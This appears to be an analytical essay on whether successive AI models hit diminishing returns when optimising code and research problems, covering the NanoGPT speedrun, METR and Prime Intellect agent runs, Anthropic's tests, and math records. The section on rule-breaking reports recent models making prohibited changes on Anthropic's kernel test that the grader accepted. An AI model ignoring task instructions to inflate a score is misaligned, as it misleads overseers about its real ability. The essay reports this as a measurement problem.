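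METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Upgrading a software library counted as shallow, for example, and new research that others widely adopted counted as a breakthrough. The shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, while the deeper ones contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made with help from the coding agent Claude Code.

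Contestants kept finding deep ideas late in the contest. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the time of each record since January 2025. Of records 22 to 78 in that list, record 62 cut the time the most, by 5.3%. METR rated that record as deep. It added a table in which the network looks up information about each pair of neighbouring tokens.

The project's history credits four of the 77 records to AI agents, each alongside a human. Specialised companies built all four agents for research and optimisation.

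| Record | AI system | Change | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better coordination between chips and a change to the network's connections | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Faster code for computing the loss | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | Better use of memory | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | New settings for learning rate and text length | 1.3% |

Together the four cut the time by about 3.8%. Over the same stretch, from record 32 to record 77, all contributors combined cut it by 46%. Station also found that the compiled program had not been applying one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

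METR rated all four of the agents' successes as shallow or moderate, but a random sample of recent human records would have received similar ratings. Four successes are also too few to compare agents with people, especially since nobody has published how many attempts failed or how much guidance the agents had.

AI agents kept contributing after METR's count. In June 2026 Backlist, a site that ranks posts from X, featured Yiping Wang's post about an AI system from Recursive_SI that had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 3%. Brunborg's list goes from 79.2 to 76.26 seconds at about that point, with no entry at 77.34, so it is unclear where this result fits in the official series.

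### The cost of each further 1%

METR's estimate of $2,500 in human labour for a further 1% improvement comes from two sources. In July 2026 METR reported interviews with two contributors who had set 25 of the first 82 records. They recalled spending 5 to 40 hours on each of six of those records, or about 140 hours in all. Those six records improved the time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours of work per 1%.

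METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours of work behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. For the six records with known hours, the model's total was 37% too low, so METR scaled the model's estimates up. The scaled estimates average 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. They put the whole contest at about 1,650 hours of human work by April 2026, worth about $250,000.

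The resources needed for each 1% improvement showed no clear rise as the record time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This means β in the Jones law was close to zero, so proportional returns were not diminishing. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range, because it expects each further 1% to take more work as gains accumulate.

That doubt is reasonable, because the range covers just one doubling of speed. If β were 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, one doubling would have raised the work needed for a 1% gain by only 15%. METR's data are too rough to detect such a small rise. For instance, the contributor of record 46 reported 40 hours of work, mostly reading and experimenting, while the AI's estimate was about 7. A β of 1 would have doubled the work needed, which would be easier to detect.

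The effort per improvement can also stay flat while ideas get harder to find. Both contributors said their tools and intuitions had improved since they started, but that this was offset by having fewer ideas left to try. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them tinkered for about 20 hours before seeing the first sign of a single record.

Over the whole contest, the cost did rise. Before about record 19, each 1% took around $200 of labour, less than a tenth of the later figure. Much of the early work copied techniques that other researchers had already developed, and METR estimates that an original change takes roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one. The cost rose steeply once, when contributors had used up most of the ready-made ideas, and then stayed nearly constant for a long stretch.

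### METR's agents and their expenditure horizons

An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a human spending the same money achieve equal improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR started six AI models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the rent of 32 H100 chips for experiments. METR then ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, because a lucky run can look like progress. The repeat runs showed no gain from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, although both had appeared to improve the program. The other four models had made real improvements.

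| Model | Real improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

The lowest horizon among the four successful models was $600. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%, compared with 1.5% for the best agent.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400, which is more than the agent spent. The agents' improvements are small regardless of this assumption.

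Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used the chips inefficiently. A better set-up could make the same improvements cheaper, but METR does not expect it to increase the maximum improvement the agents can find. People used far less computing, and each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

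METR asked the contest's maintainer which changes by the two best agents should be added to the official program. The table shows the larger changes.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer training steps, with more of them spent on long passages | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | A shorter span of text for some of the network's layers in the last stage | about 0.6% | Acceptable, but less general |
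| Opus 4.8 | Training past the planned end until the loss touches the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the final layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network when the loss is just above the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | A faster way of feeding text to the chips | 0.4% | Good |

The two rejected changes fit the program too closely to the exact target loss of 3.28. A model that stops training when its loss first reaches that value may have stopped on a random dip, without having learned any faster. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, which lowers the useful gains to roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

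The maintainer called the faster text feed the "coolest one" and most of the rest "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, mostly new combinations of a few settings. Much as the apple-picking model predicts, the agents made quick gains at first and then very few, even though they still had thousands of dollars to spend.

Record 78 already contained some work by AI agents, including Station's, which may have left less for METR's agents to find. METR also could not rule out that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on this contest. When METR started agents from a much older record, it found signs that the models had learned later improvements during training.

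### Successive models on the optimiser track

The speedrun also has a track for optimisers. The score is the number of training steps (single adjustments of the network) needed to reach the target loss. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, presents 153 runs by 18 AI models on this track in August 2026. The company used a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

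According to *The LLMs yearn for the spines* (Wayne, 2026), GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026 and Opus 4.8 in late May. Opus 5 and Fable 5 belong to Anthropic's next generation, and the table lists those two in order of their results.

| Model | Fewest steps | Steps saved beyond the row above | Length of run | Fewest steps after 24 hours | Steps saved beyond the row above, at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
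| Baseline | 3,290 | – | – | 3,290 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 56 | 1.1 days | 3,234 | 56 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 216 | 3.0 days | 3,180 | 54 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 98 | 2.9 days | 3,045 | 135 |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 194 | 8.7 days | 3,010 | 35 |

GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 closed 54% and Fable 5 closed 82%. The gain from one model to the next does not shrink steadily in any column. But the full-run column exaggerates the differences between the models, because Fable 5 ran for about three times as long as Opus 5 and eight times as long as GPT-5.5. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5.

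At two other companies, the newer model made a larger gain than its predecessor. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, saved 50 steps in its first 24 hours, and its successor K3 saved a further 105 in the same time. At OpenAI, GPT-5.5 saved 56 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol saved a further 74. So on this problem, the first capable model did not find most of the available improvement.

Returns diminished within some runs. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, so its average daily gain fell to about an eighth of the first day's. But it kept finding improvements long after weaker models had almost stopped. Muse Spark 1.1 saved 50 steps on its first day and only 8 more over the next 2.7 days. It ran 489 experiments in total, while Opus 5 saved 370 steps with only 292.

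In terms of the apple-picking model, the stronger models seem to have had a longer reach as well as a higher search rate. The harness, the software around a model, also mattered. Kimi K3 got down to 2,930 steps in 3.6 days with a harness called prime-agent, but only to 2,974 in 5.1 days with one called kimi-code.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, each model started from the baseline, not from its predecessor's best design. Fable 5's design needed 292 fewer steps than Opus 4.8's, a reduction of about 9.7%, so at least that much improvement was still possible, but Fable 5 might not have found it by starting from Opus 4.8's program. Second, newer models may have read about more of the human records during training, so some of their extra gain may come from recall rather than discovery.

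The set-up also differed between runs. Prime Intellect labels the GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 runs as coming from a "serial era", and some models, including Grok 4.6, were still running when it compiled the table.

In an earlier set of runs, which Prime Intellect reported in May 2026, Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, better than a human baseline of 2,990. The newer Opus 4.8 did worse in August, probably because the agents in the May runs could build on human records. Over about 10,000 training runs, the May agents were very good at testing settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Opus repeatedly stopped and had to be restarted, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

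By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. If the best human result in May was 2,990, people cut the step count by a further 13% in about three months, just after an agent had overtaken them.

### Two plateaus that ended

From January to July 2025 the record on the main track stayed close to three minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) lists 16 improvements that then lowered the world record (WR), ten in machine learning and six in engineering. Each saved between half a second and four seconds, and together they saved about 28 seconds. A commenter on the post had believed that the contest was saturated after its first 15-fold gain.

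For more than a year afterwards, small steps, most of them below 2%, brought the time down to 67.56 seconds. Then a single record cut it to 39.9 seconds by combining several changes. It used 8-bit numbers for more of the arithmetic, made the network shallower and computed probabilities for only a sample of the possible tokens early in training. It also included a table with 84.6 million rows of information about short sequences of tokens, similar to the table in record 62 but much larger.

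On 28 October 2026 Brunborg announced a time of 6.702 seconds. This single record cut the time by 83.2%, slightly more than the 81.4% cut by all the other records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg's method relies on *n-grams*, sequences of *n* tokens. The machine that holds the eight H100 chips also has ordinary processors, which earlier entries had left mostly idle. Brunborg used these processors to go through 37 billion tokens of training text and record which tokens follow each n-gram. When the language model predicts a token, it receives the most common continuations as hints, and during training it learns how much weight to give them.

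Hints help most with passages the model has little chance of learning on its own. A line from *The Merchant of Venice* may occur only a few times in 37 billion tokens, and probably never in the much smaller part of the text the model trains on. Without hints, the model's loss on such passages is between 3.4 and 4.6, so it typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 to 3%. With hints, the loss falls to between 0.03 and 0.19, or a probability of 83 to 97%. But most of the overall gain comes from ordinary text, such as stock phrases and birthday wishes.

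Lower loss on some tokens saves training time because the target is an average loss. Suppose hints cover a fifth of the tokens and bring the loss on them down to 1. The model then needs a loss of only 3.85 on the rest to reach the target of 3.28, which takes much less training.

| Stage | Record time | Speed-up since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | – |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 15 times |
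| March 2026 | 85.6 s | 2.1 times |
| Last record before the two large drops | 67.6 s | 1.3 times |
| First large drop | 39.9 s | 1.7 times |
| Second large drop, 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | 6.0 times |

Progress slowed up to March 2026. The first 15-fold speedup took eight months, and the next doubling took more than a year. The record then fell to 6.7 seconds in about seven months. At the pace between January 2025 and March 2026, it would have reached that time in about March 2030, or later if progress had kept slowing.

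An extrapolation from costs is no better. Going from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in steps of 1% would take about 177 steps. At $2,500 each, they would cost roughly $440,000, well above METR's estimate for all the human labour in the contest up to April 2026. METR's $2,500 figure is for adding one more small improvement to a program of the existing kind, so it could not include a method that nobody had yet tried.

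The new record also changes how to interpret the results of METR's agents. They started at 85.56 seconds, and the best of them stopped after an improvement of about 1.5%. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 0.6% of the distance from record 78 to Brunborg's time. The agents ran out of improvements they could find, at least with that budget and set-up, when much more improvement was still possible.

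It is also unclear whether AI was responsible for the second drop. Brunborg describes the hints as a personal project. The list of records gives the technical changes behind each one but doesn't credit a person or an AI system, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed to either drop.

One could object that retrieval sidesteps the problem. Most contributors had been looking for faster ways to train a network, whereas Brunborg's system meets the target partly by looking text up, and it needs its table whenever someone uses it. But the *modded-nanogpt* rules define the task as producing a probability model of the validation text, and a network with a lookup table qualifies. On that reading, the rules had left room for this improvement since 2024. If the organisers excluded retrieved hints, the task would become a different design problem with a higher minimum time, and the record would return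 to 39.9 seconds.

The objection is stronger for AI research in general. METR warns that methods that work on a network of GPT-2's size may not work on models about a thousand times larger. Muon did also work on large models, but a table of hints may be less useful to them because, as Lambert said, a lower loss does not reliably make a model more useful.

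## Other design problems tried by successive AI systems

The pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun might be specific to that problem. Successive AI systems have also worked on a programming test for job applicants, a set of small machine-learning tasks and several old problems in mathematics. The gains between generations shrank on some of these problems and grew on others.

### Anthropic's hiring test

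Since early 2024 Anthropic has tested job applicants by asking them to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip. The score is the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) the program needs. Hume describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how new Claude models twice forced a redesign of the test.

Hume, who wrote the test, found in May 2025 that Opus 4 beat almost all human applicants within the four-hour limit. The second version therefore started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and had a two-hour limit. Its starting program took 18,532 cycles, according to Anthropic's public page for the test. In November Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit.

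| Model | Working time | Cycles | Speed-up over the row above | Cut in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | 18,532 | – | – |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | many hours | 2,164 | 8.6 times | 88% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | 1.4 times | 28% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 1.04 times | 4% |
| Opus 4.5 with a better harness | many hours | 1,363 | 1.09 times | 8% |

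Nobody has proved how few cycles the task needs. The percentages in the last column are calculated as if the answer were zero, the lowest conceivable number, so each is the minimum share of the remaining gap that the model could have closed. Solutions below 1,363 cycles were certainly possible, because when Anthropic released the test to the public, the fastest human solution, written with no time limit, was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved.

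On this problem, the gains between generations shrank even when measured as ratios. But the first gain depends on how slow the starting program was. If Hume had started everyone with a program that took 4,000 cycles, Opus 4 would have made it only 1.8 times as fast. The later rows avoid this difficulty because they compare one model's result with another's, but there are few of them and the models worked for different lengths of time.

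Opus 4.5's results show how much working time and the harness matter. It reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session and 1,579 after two hours in a harness built for long runs. Another nine and a half hours in that harness cut the count by only 6%. Anthropic then improved the harness, and the same model reached 1,363.

In the ordinary session, Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour and then stopped. It had concluded, as most human applicants do, that the chip's memory could not supply data any faster. After Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it thought for a while and found a trick that got around the memory limit. A plateau caused by a mistaken belief about the limit can therefore end without a stronger model, if somebody supplies evidence that a better design exists.

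Hume's attempts to replace the test also show that how far a model gets depends on the type of problem. The first replacement involved rearranging data on a chip without causing delays in its memory. Opus 4.5 failed at first, then solved it with a larger thinking budget. Hume attributed this success to the choice of problem, since engineers have struggled with it on many kinds of chip and Claude had plenty of training data to draw on. The next replacement used puzzles with a tiny, strange set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume gave it, and colleagues confirmed that people new to the puzzles could still beat the model.

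### Speed-up tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a report on capabilities and risks, with each major model. For about a year it reported the same tests in these cards, including one in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the training runs on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. An expert's solution was 4 times as fast as the starting code, a speedup that Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work.

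In June 2026 Anthropic found that earlier tests had run on several types of processor, which distorted the speed-ups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives new results for ten models on identical hardware, each averaged over roughly 30 attempts. Mythos Preview's average speed-up rose from 42 to 61 times, a change larger than the gap between some neighbouring generations. Anthropic had earlier reported speed-ups of about 3 times for Opus 4 and 52 times for Mythos Preview. The new figures are 3.95 and 60.81, which reduces the ratio between the two models from about 17 to about 15.

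The table lists each model that beat all earlier ones on the corrected test.

| Model | Date | Average speed-up | Ratio to the previous best | Share of the remaining time removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3.95 times | 3.95 | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 6.55 times | 1.66 | 40% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.45 times | 2.51 | 60% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.75 times | 1.87 | 47% |
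| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 35.52 times | 1.16 | 13% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 60.81 times | 1.71 | 42% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 69.61 times | 1.14 | 13% |

If the original code takes 100 seconds, Opus 4 saves 75 of them, Sonnet 4.5 saves a further 10 and Mythos 5 saves only 0.2 more than its predecessors. Opus 4, the first capable model, found most of the improvement in seconds but covered only 32% of the distance to Mythos 5's result on a logarithmic scale. Four of the six later steps were speed-ups of more than 1.6 times, and the largest of them was not the first.

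The last step looks like a slowdown. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the best average speed-up doubled about every two and a half months. At that pace, Mythos 5 would have reached about 100 times.

But Mythos 5 was also only slightly stronger than Mythos Preview overall. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with overlapping error ranges. A small gain from a small increase in ability is not evidence that the problem is running out of improvements unless a much stronger model also gains little.

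The same two models also took four other tests. The older models' results in the next table come from the Opus 4.5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Change from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (best attempt) | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times | 431 times | 8% faster |
| Forecasting (squared error) | 5.71 | 5.86 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 1% less error |
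| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 4% worse |
| Writing a compiler (hard tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 85.3% | 36% of the remaining gap |

The compiler test is the only one with an obvious maximum score, 100%. Mythos Preview passed 7.8 percentage points more of the tests than Opus 4.5, closing 26% of the gap to 100%. Mythos 5 then gained another 8.1 points, closing 36% of the remaining gap. The gains grew both in points and as a share of the gap, although the forecasting results of the same pair of models barely changed. A small gain between two models on one problem is therefore weak evidence about the gain between them on another.

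On the kernel test, a better harness raised the speed-up about as much as several newer models did. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. Four months later, Mythos 5 reached 431-fold with the standard harness. Either the ceiling is close to 430-fold, or the two results are similar by coincidence. Anthropic's estimates of how long experts would need suggest steep diminishing returns at this level. It equates a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of expert work, a 200-fold one with 8 hours and a 300-fold one with 40 hours. Going from one hour to 8 therefore multiplies the speed-up by 50, while going from 8 to 40 multiplies it by only 1.5.

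According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company skipped these tests in September because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. A model can pass a human baseline without reaching the best possible score, so the end of the series doesn't show how much improvement was left.

In a related test that partly continues this comparison, METR gave Mythos 5.1 a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. In November METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance on the same test and on what Anthropic had told the evaluators. However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for tasks like this one. If so, part of the gain comes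 from practice on similar problems and may not carry over to the rest of AI research.

### Records in mathematics

The goal of some mathematical problems is to find the best example of an object, such as an arrangement of circles, and anyone can check a new example by computer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the agent that sped up part of Gemini's training, writes programs that build such examples. It keeps the programs that score best and uses a language model to vary them. TTT-Discover, which appeared in January 2026, also continues to train the language model while it works on a single problem.

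Both systems tried Erdős's problem of splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two groups of *n*. Subtracting each number in the second group from each number in the first gives a list of differences, and the aim is to make the most common one occur as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences. For large *n*, mathematicians have proved that the most common difference must occur at least 0.379005*n* times. The score is the lowest multiple of *n* that anyone has achieved.

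Another problem is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles' total area cannot exceed that of the square, which limits the sum of the radii to 2.877. The true maximum must be lower, because circles always leave gaps.

| Problem | Found by | Score | Ratio to the previous best | Share of the gap to the proved limit closed |
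|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | Jan Kristian Haugland, 2016 | 0.380927 | – | – |
| | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 0.380924 | 1.000008 | 0.2% |
| | TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 0.380876 | 1.0001 | 2.5% |
| 26 circles (higher is better) | Best before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 | – | – |
| | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 2.63586 | 1.0007 | 0.8% |
| | ShinkaEvolve, September 2025 | 2.63598 | 1.00005 | 0.05% |
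| | TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 2.63598 | 1 | 0% |

On the overlap problem, the second AI system's gain was 16 times as large as the first's, but with the circles, the gains quickly fell to nothing. ShinkaEvolve, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and TTT-Discover both reached 2.63598, which suggests that this is the maximum or very close to it. If so, AlphaEvolve had already closed more than 90% of the gap to that maximum, though only 0.8% of the gap to the limit implied by the square's area. The matching results don't prove that 2.63598 is the maximum, because the systems may rely on similar numerical methods that get stuck in the same arrangement.

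TTT-Discover made the larger gain on the overlap problem, but not necessarily because it had a stronger language model. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and much of its advantage came from training on the problem itself. The "generations" compared here therefore differ in search method as much as in language model.

People could still make large improvements too. AlphaEvolve also worked on a constant that compares how many different sums and how many different differences two sets of whole numbers can have. It raised the best known value from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Within weeks Robert Gerbicz found a way to use far larger sets and raised the value to 1.17305, a slightly larger gain. His set had more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ numbers, too many to list, so he had to describe it by a rule. Fan Zheng then added only 0.000027.

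TTT-Discover also worked on a practical problem, a kernel used in AlphaFold. Cunningham and Shetty report that its version beat the best human ones by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task judged its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". They thought most human entries had fallen short in combining complex operations into one. TTT-Discover therefore extended the record without a new idea, by carrying through an improvement that people already knew how to make.

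### Memory, rule-breaking and missing failures

As with the NanoGPT records, later models may have seen earlier solutions during training. Anthropic has published its hiring test, and anyone can post a fast program for it. The mathematical records are also public, often with the code that produced them. To measure how much seeing earlier solutions helps, researchers would need problems whose solutions had stayed private.

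Some scores also include gains from prohibited changes. Earlier versions of Anthropic's kernel test ruled out certain changes, but repeated prompts to see whether the model could do more often led recent models to make them, and the automatic grader accepted them. A more persistent model could therefore have seemed better at optimisation when it was only more willing to ignore instructions. Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable, and the version in the table above has no such restrictions.

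Averages can also understate a model's ability. Opus 4.8 sped up the language-model training by an average of 33 times, well below the 51 times of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic read its attempts and found that it typically did one further round of improvements and then judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so most of the drop in the average came from stopping early.

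Lists of records leave out such drops. In Anthropic's re-run of ten models, three scored lower than the model released just before them, so they don't appear in the table of successive bests. AlphaEvolve's published results cover more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. The overlap and circle problems both belong to that fifth, so the system's gains on them are larger than its typical gain. For most problems given to AI agents, nobody has published how many attempts produced nothing.

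### Gains within a single run

An agent's progress can slow during a run even when the next model will make a large gain. In March 2026, in a project called autoresearch, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the code for training a small language model. Each test took about five minutes on one chip. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked and could be combined. Together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%.

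About one change in 35 succeeded, and each success brought an average improvement of a little over half a per cent. A searcher that tried 700 unrelated designs would expect to find a new best only about seven times, so the agent probably gained something from building on its earlier results. Most of the changes were small, such as new settings for the optimiser. Some were to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and changing it usually affects the result by chance without improving the method. Karpathy still considered the improvements real, and had not found them when working on the code by hand.

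These totals do not show whether successes became rarer over the two days. The benchmark *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly. It gave five AI models the job of improving a weaker AI agent by retraining its language model, rewriting its harness, or both. Each run had up to 24 hours, four GPUs and $100 to spend on a "teacher" model that could produce training examples.

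The finished agents had to repair software, use a command line, operate apps, handle customer-service requests and use tools over long conversations. The five models each made three attempts at every task. During a run, the model could test a candidate agent on one set of problems, but the final score came from a separate set it never saw.

Of the 28 runs that improved on the starting agent and passed a check for cheating, 25 made their largest gain with the first candidate. That candidate typically supplied about three quarters of the total gain. When a run tested five or more candidates, those in the second half of the later testing were less than half as likely to set a record as those in the first half.

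Records become rarer even in a random search, so Xiao and colleagues compared the runs with versions in which they had shuffled the order of the candidates. The real runs set records more often than the shuffled versions in the first half, but not in the second. By then, the models were no longer learning enough from their earlier tests to do better than a random order.

Part of the early jump comes from how the benchmark counts steps. The first step includes everything a model does before it tests its first candidate, which may involve many separate changes. The starting agents also scored only 1.09% on average. On the software-repair task, for example, the base model could not follow the required format for its actions, and fixing this alone brought a large gain. The first step would have had less to improve if the agents had already worked well.

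The five models differed widely, even though all had the same budget. Xiao and colleagues' reference agent, built from a version of the language model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, scored 37.42% on average.

| Model doing the research | Average score of the finished agents | Share of the gap to the reference closed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.93% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.40% | 23% |
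| GLM-5.3 | 12.24% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.19% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.23% | 83% |

So returns diminished within the runs, but a stronger model still achieved far more than a weaker one. On the tasks with apps, both Astra and Opus 5 started from a score of zero and beat the reference. But, as on the NanoGPT optimiser track, no model started from another's finished design.

The runs also show one reason the weaker models stalled. On the command-line tasks, Qwen retrained the language model and saw no gain. It attributed this to a lack of training data, produced more and trained again. Astra tested retraining once, saw the score fall, and went back to improving the harness. The two finished with nearly the same score, so Astra's good judgement saved effort but didn't produce a better agent. Over all the tasks, though, the models that trained least often were the ones that gained the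 most from training.

Astra's progress also slowed. Its longest run tested 16 candidates on the tasks with apps. It made quick gains after the first candidate, then went through a long stretch in which only two candidates set a new best. For both, Astra had first changed the harness and then retrained the language model to suit it.

The two kinds of change affected each other, whereas the apple-picking model assumes that improvements are independent. In another of Astra's runs, the retrained model solved five more tasks than the untrained one. After a change to the harness, the same retrained model solved four fewer than the untrained one. Astra then retrained it on examples from the new harness, and it solved four more than the untrained one. A change to one part of the design could thus remove the benefit of an earlier improvement to another part and make that improvement available again.

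## How new room for improvement appears

When researchers have used up the improvements to a design, they can sometimes create room for more. Astra did this on a small scale when it changed an agent's harness and then gained from retraining the agent again. Across a field, room for improvement can appear when someone has a new idea, when designers can use a resource they couldn't before, when hardware improves or scale increases, or when another part of the system becomes the bottleneck. New resources and hardware can raise the limit on how good a design can get, whereas a new idea only helps designers get closer to the existing limit.

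### New ideas that need follow-up work

A transformer predicts the next token by using information from the earlier ones. It does this through many *attention heads*, each of which picks out a different kind of connection between tokens. In the original design, every head stores its own data about every earlier token. When the text is long, the chip spends so much time reading this data from memory that its arithmetic circuits are almost idle.

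Multi-query attention, which appeared in 2019, lets all the attention heads share one set of data, so a model with 32 heads needs only 1/32 of the storage. Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this made long texts practical but worsened performance on texts of the same length. Two later designs recovered most of the lost performance while keeping memory use low. Grouped-query attention gives each group of heads its own set of data, so 32 heads in 8 groups need a quarter of the original storage. Multi-head latent attention stores the data in compressed form.

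Both later designs repair a weakness that multi-query attention introduced, so there was little reason to look for them before 2019. The n-gram hints behind the NanoGPT record of October 2026 may also have introduced weaknesses that others can repair.

### New training data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han measured the gain from better training text. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipe and text. No run used more than 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The 2019 text came only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from across the web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

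Newer recipes alone made training 3.7 times as efficient, and newer training text alone made it 12 times as efficient. A contest that kept the training text constant would therefore have excluded most of the improvement.

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to a 44-fold improvement. But the newest recipe and text together improved on the oldest by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains therefore seem to overlap more than Patel and Han suggest in calling them mostly independent. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

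### Methods that win at larger scale

New hardware can make a previously useless method worthwhile. Training with 8-bit numbers became attractive with Nvidia's H100, which processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Its predecessor, the A100, had no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

A method's advantage can also grow with computing power. Suppose a new type of network needs a tenth as much computing power as an old one in small runs, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. In a run a thousand times as large, it would need an eightieth as much as the old one.

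In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in the history of language models. They swapped the components of a small transformer for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than twofold. The comparison started from the LSTM, the type of network that language models commonly used before the transformer. Multiplying the individual gains since then would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

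Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. An early-style transformer, without the later components, was less efficient than the modern one by about the same factor at every size. The gain from switching to transformers therefore grew with scale, while the gain from the later components stayed about the same.

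The other change that gained value with scale corrected a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. For 100 times as much computing power, their formula gives a model about 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by 10 times each in this case. The mistake did little harm in runs of the size OpenAI had tested, but more in larger ones. Byrnes thinks it lasted for two years partly for that reason, and partly because finding it took many expensive training runs.

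Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the scale of notable models in 2023.

| Change since the LSTM | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch to the transformer | 352 times |
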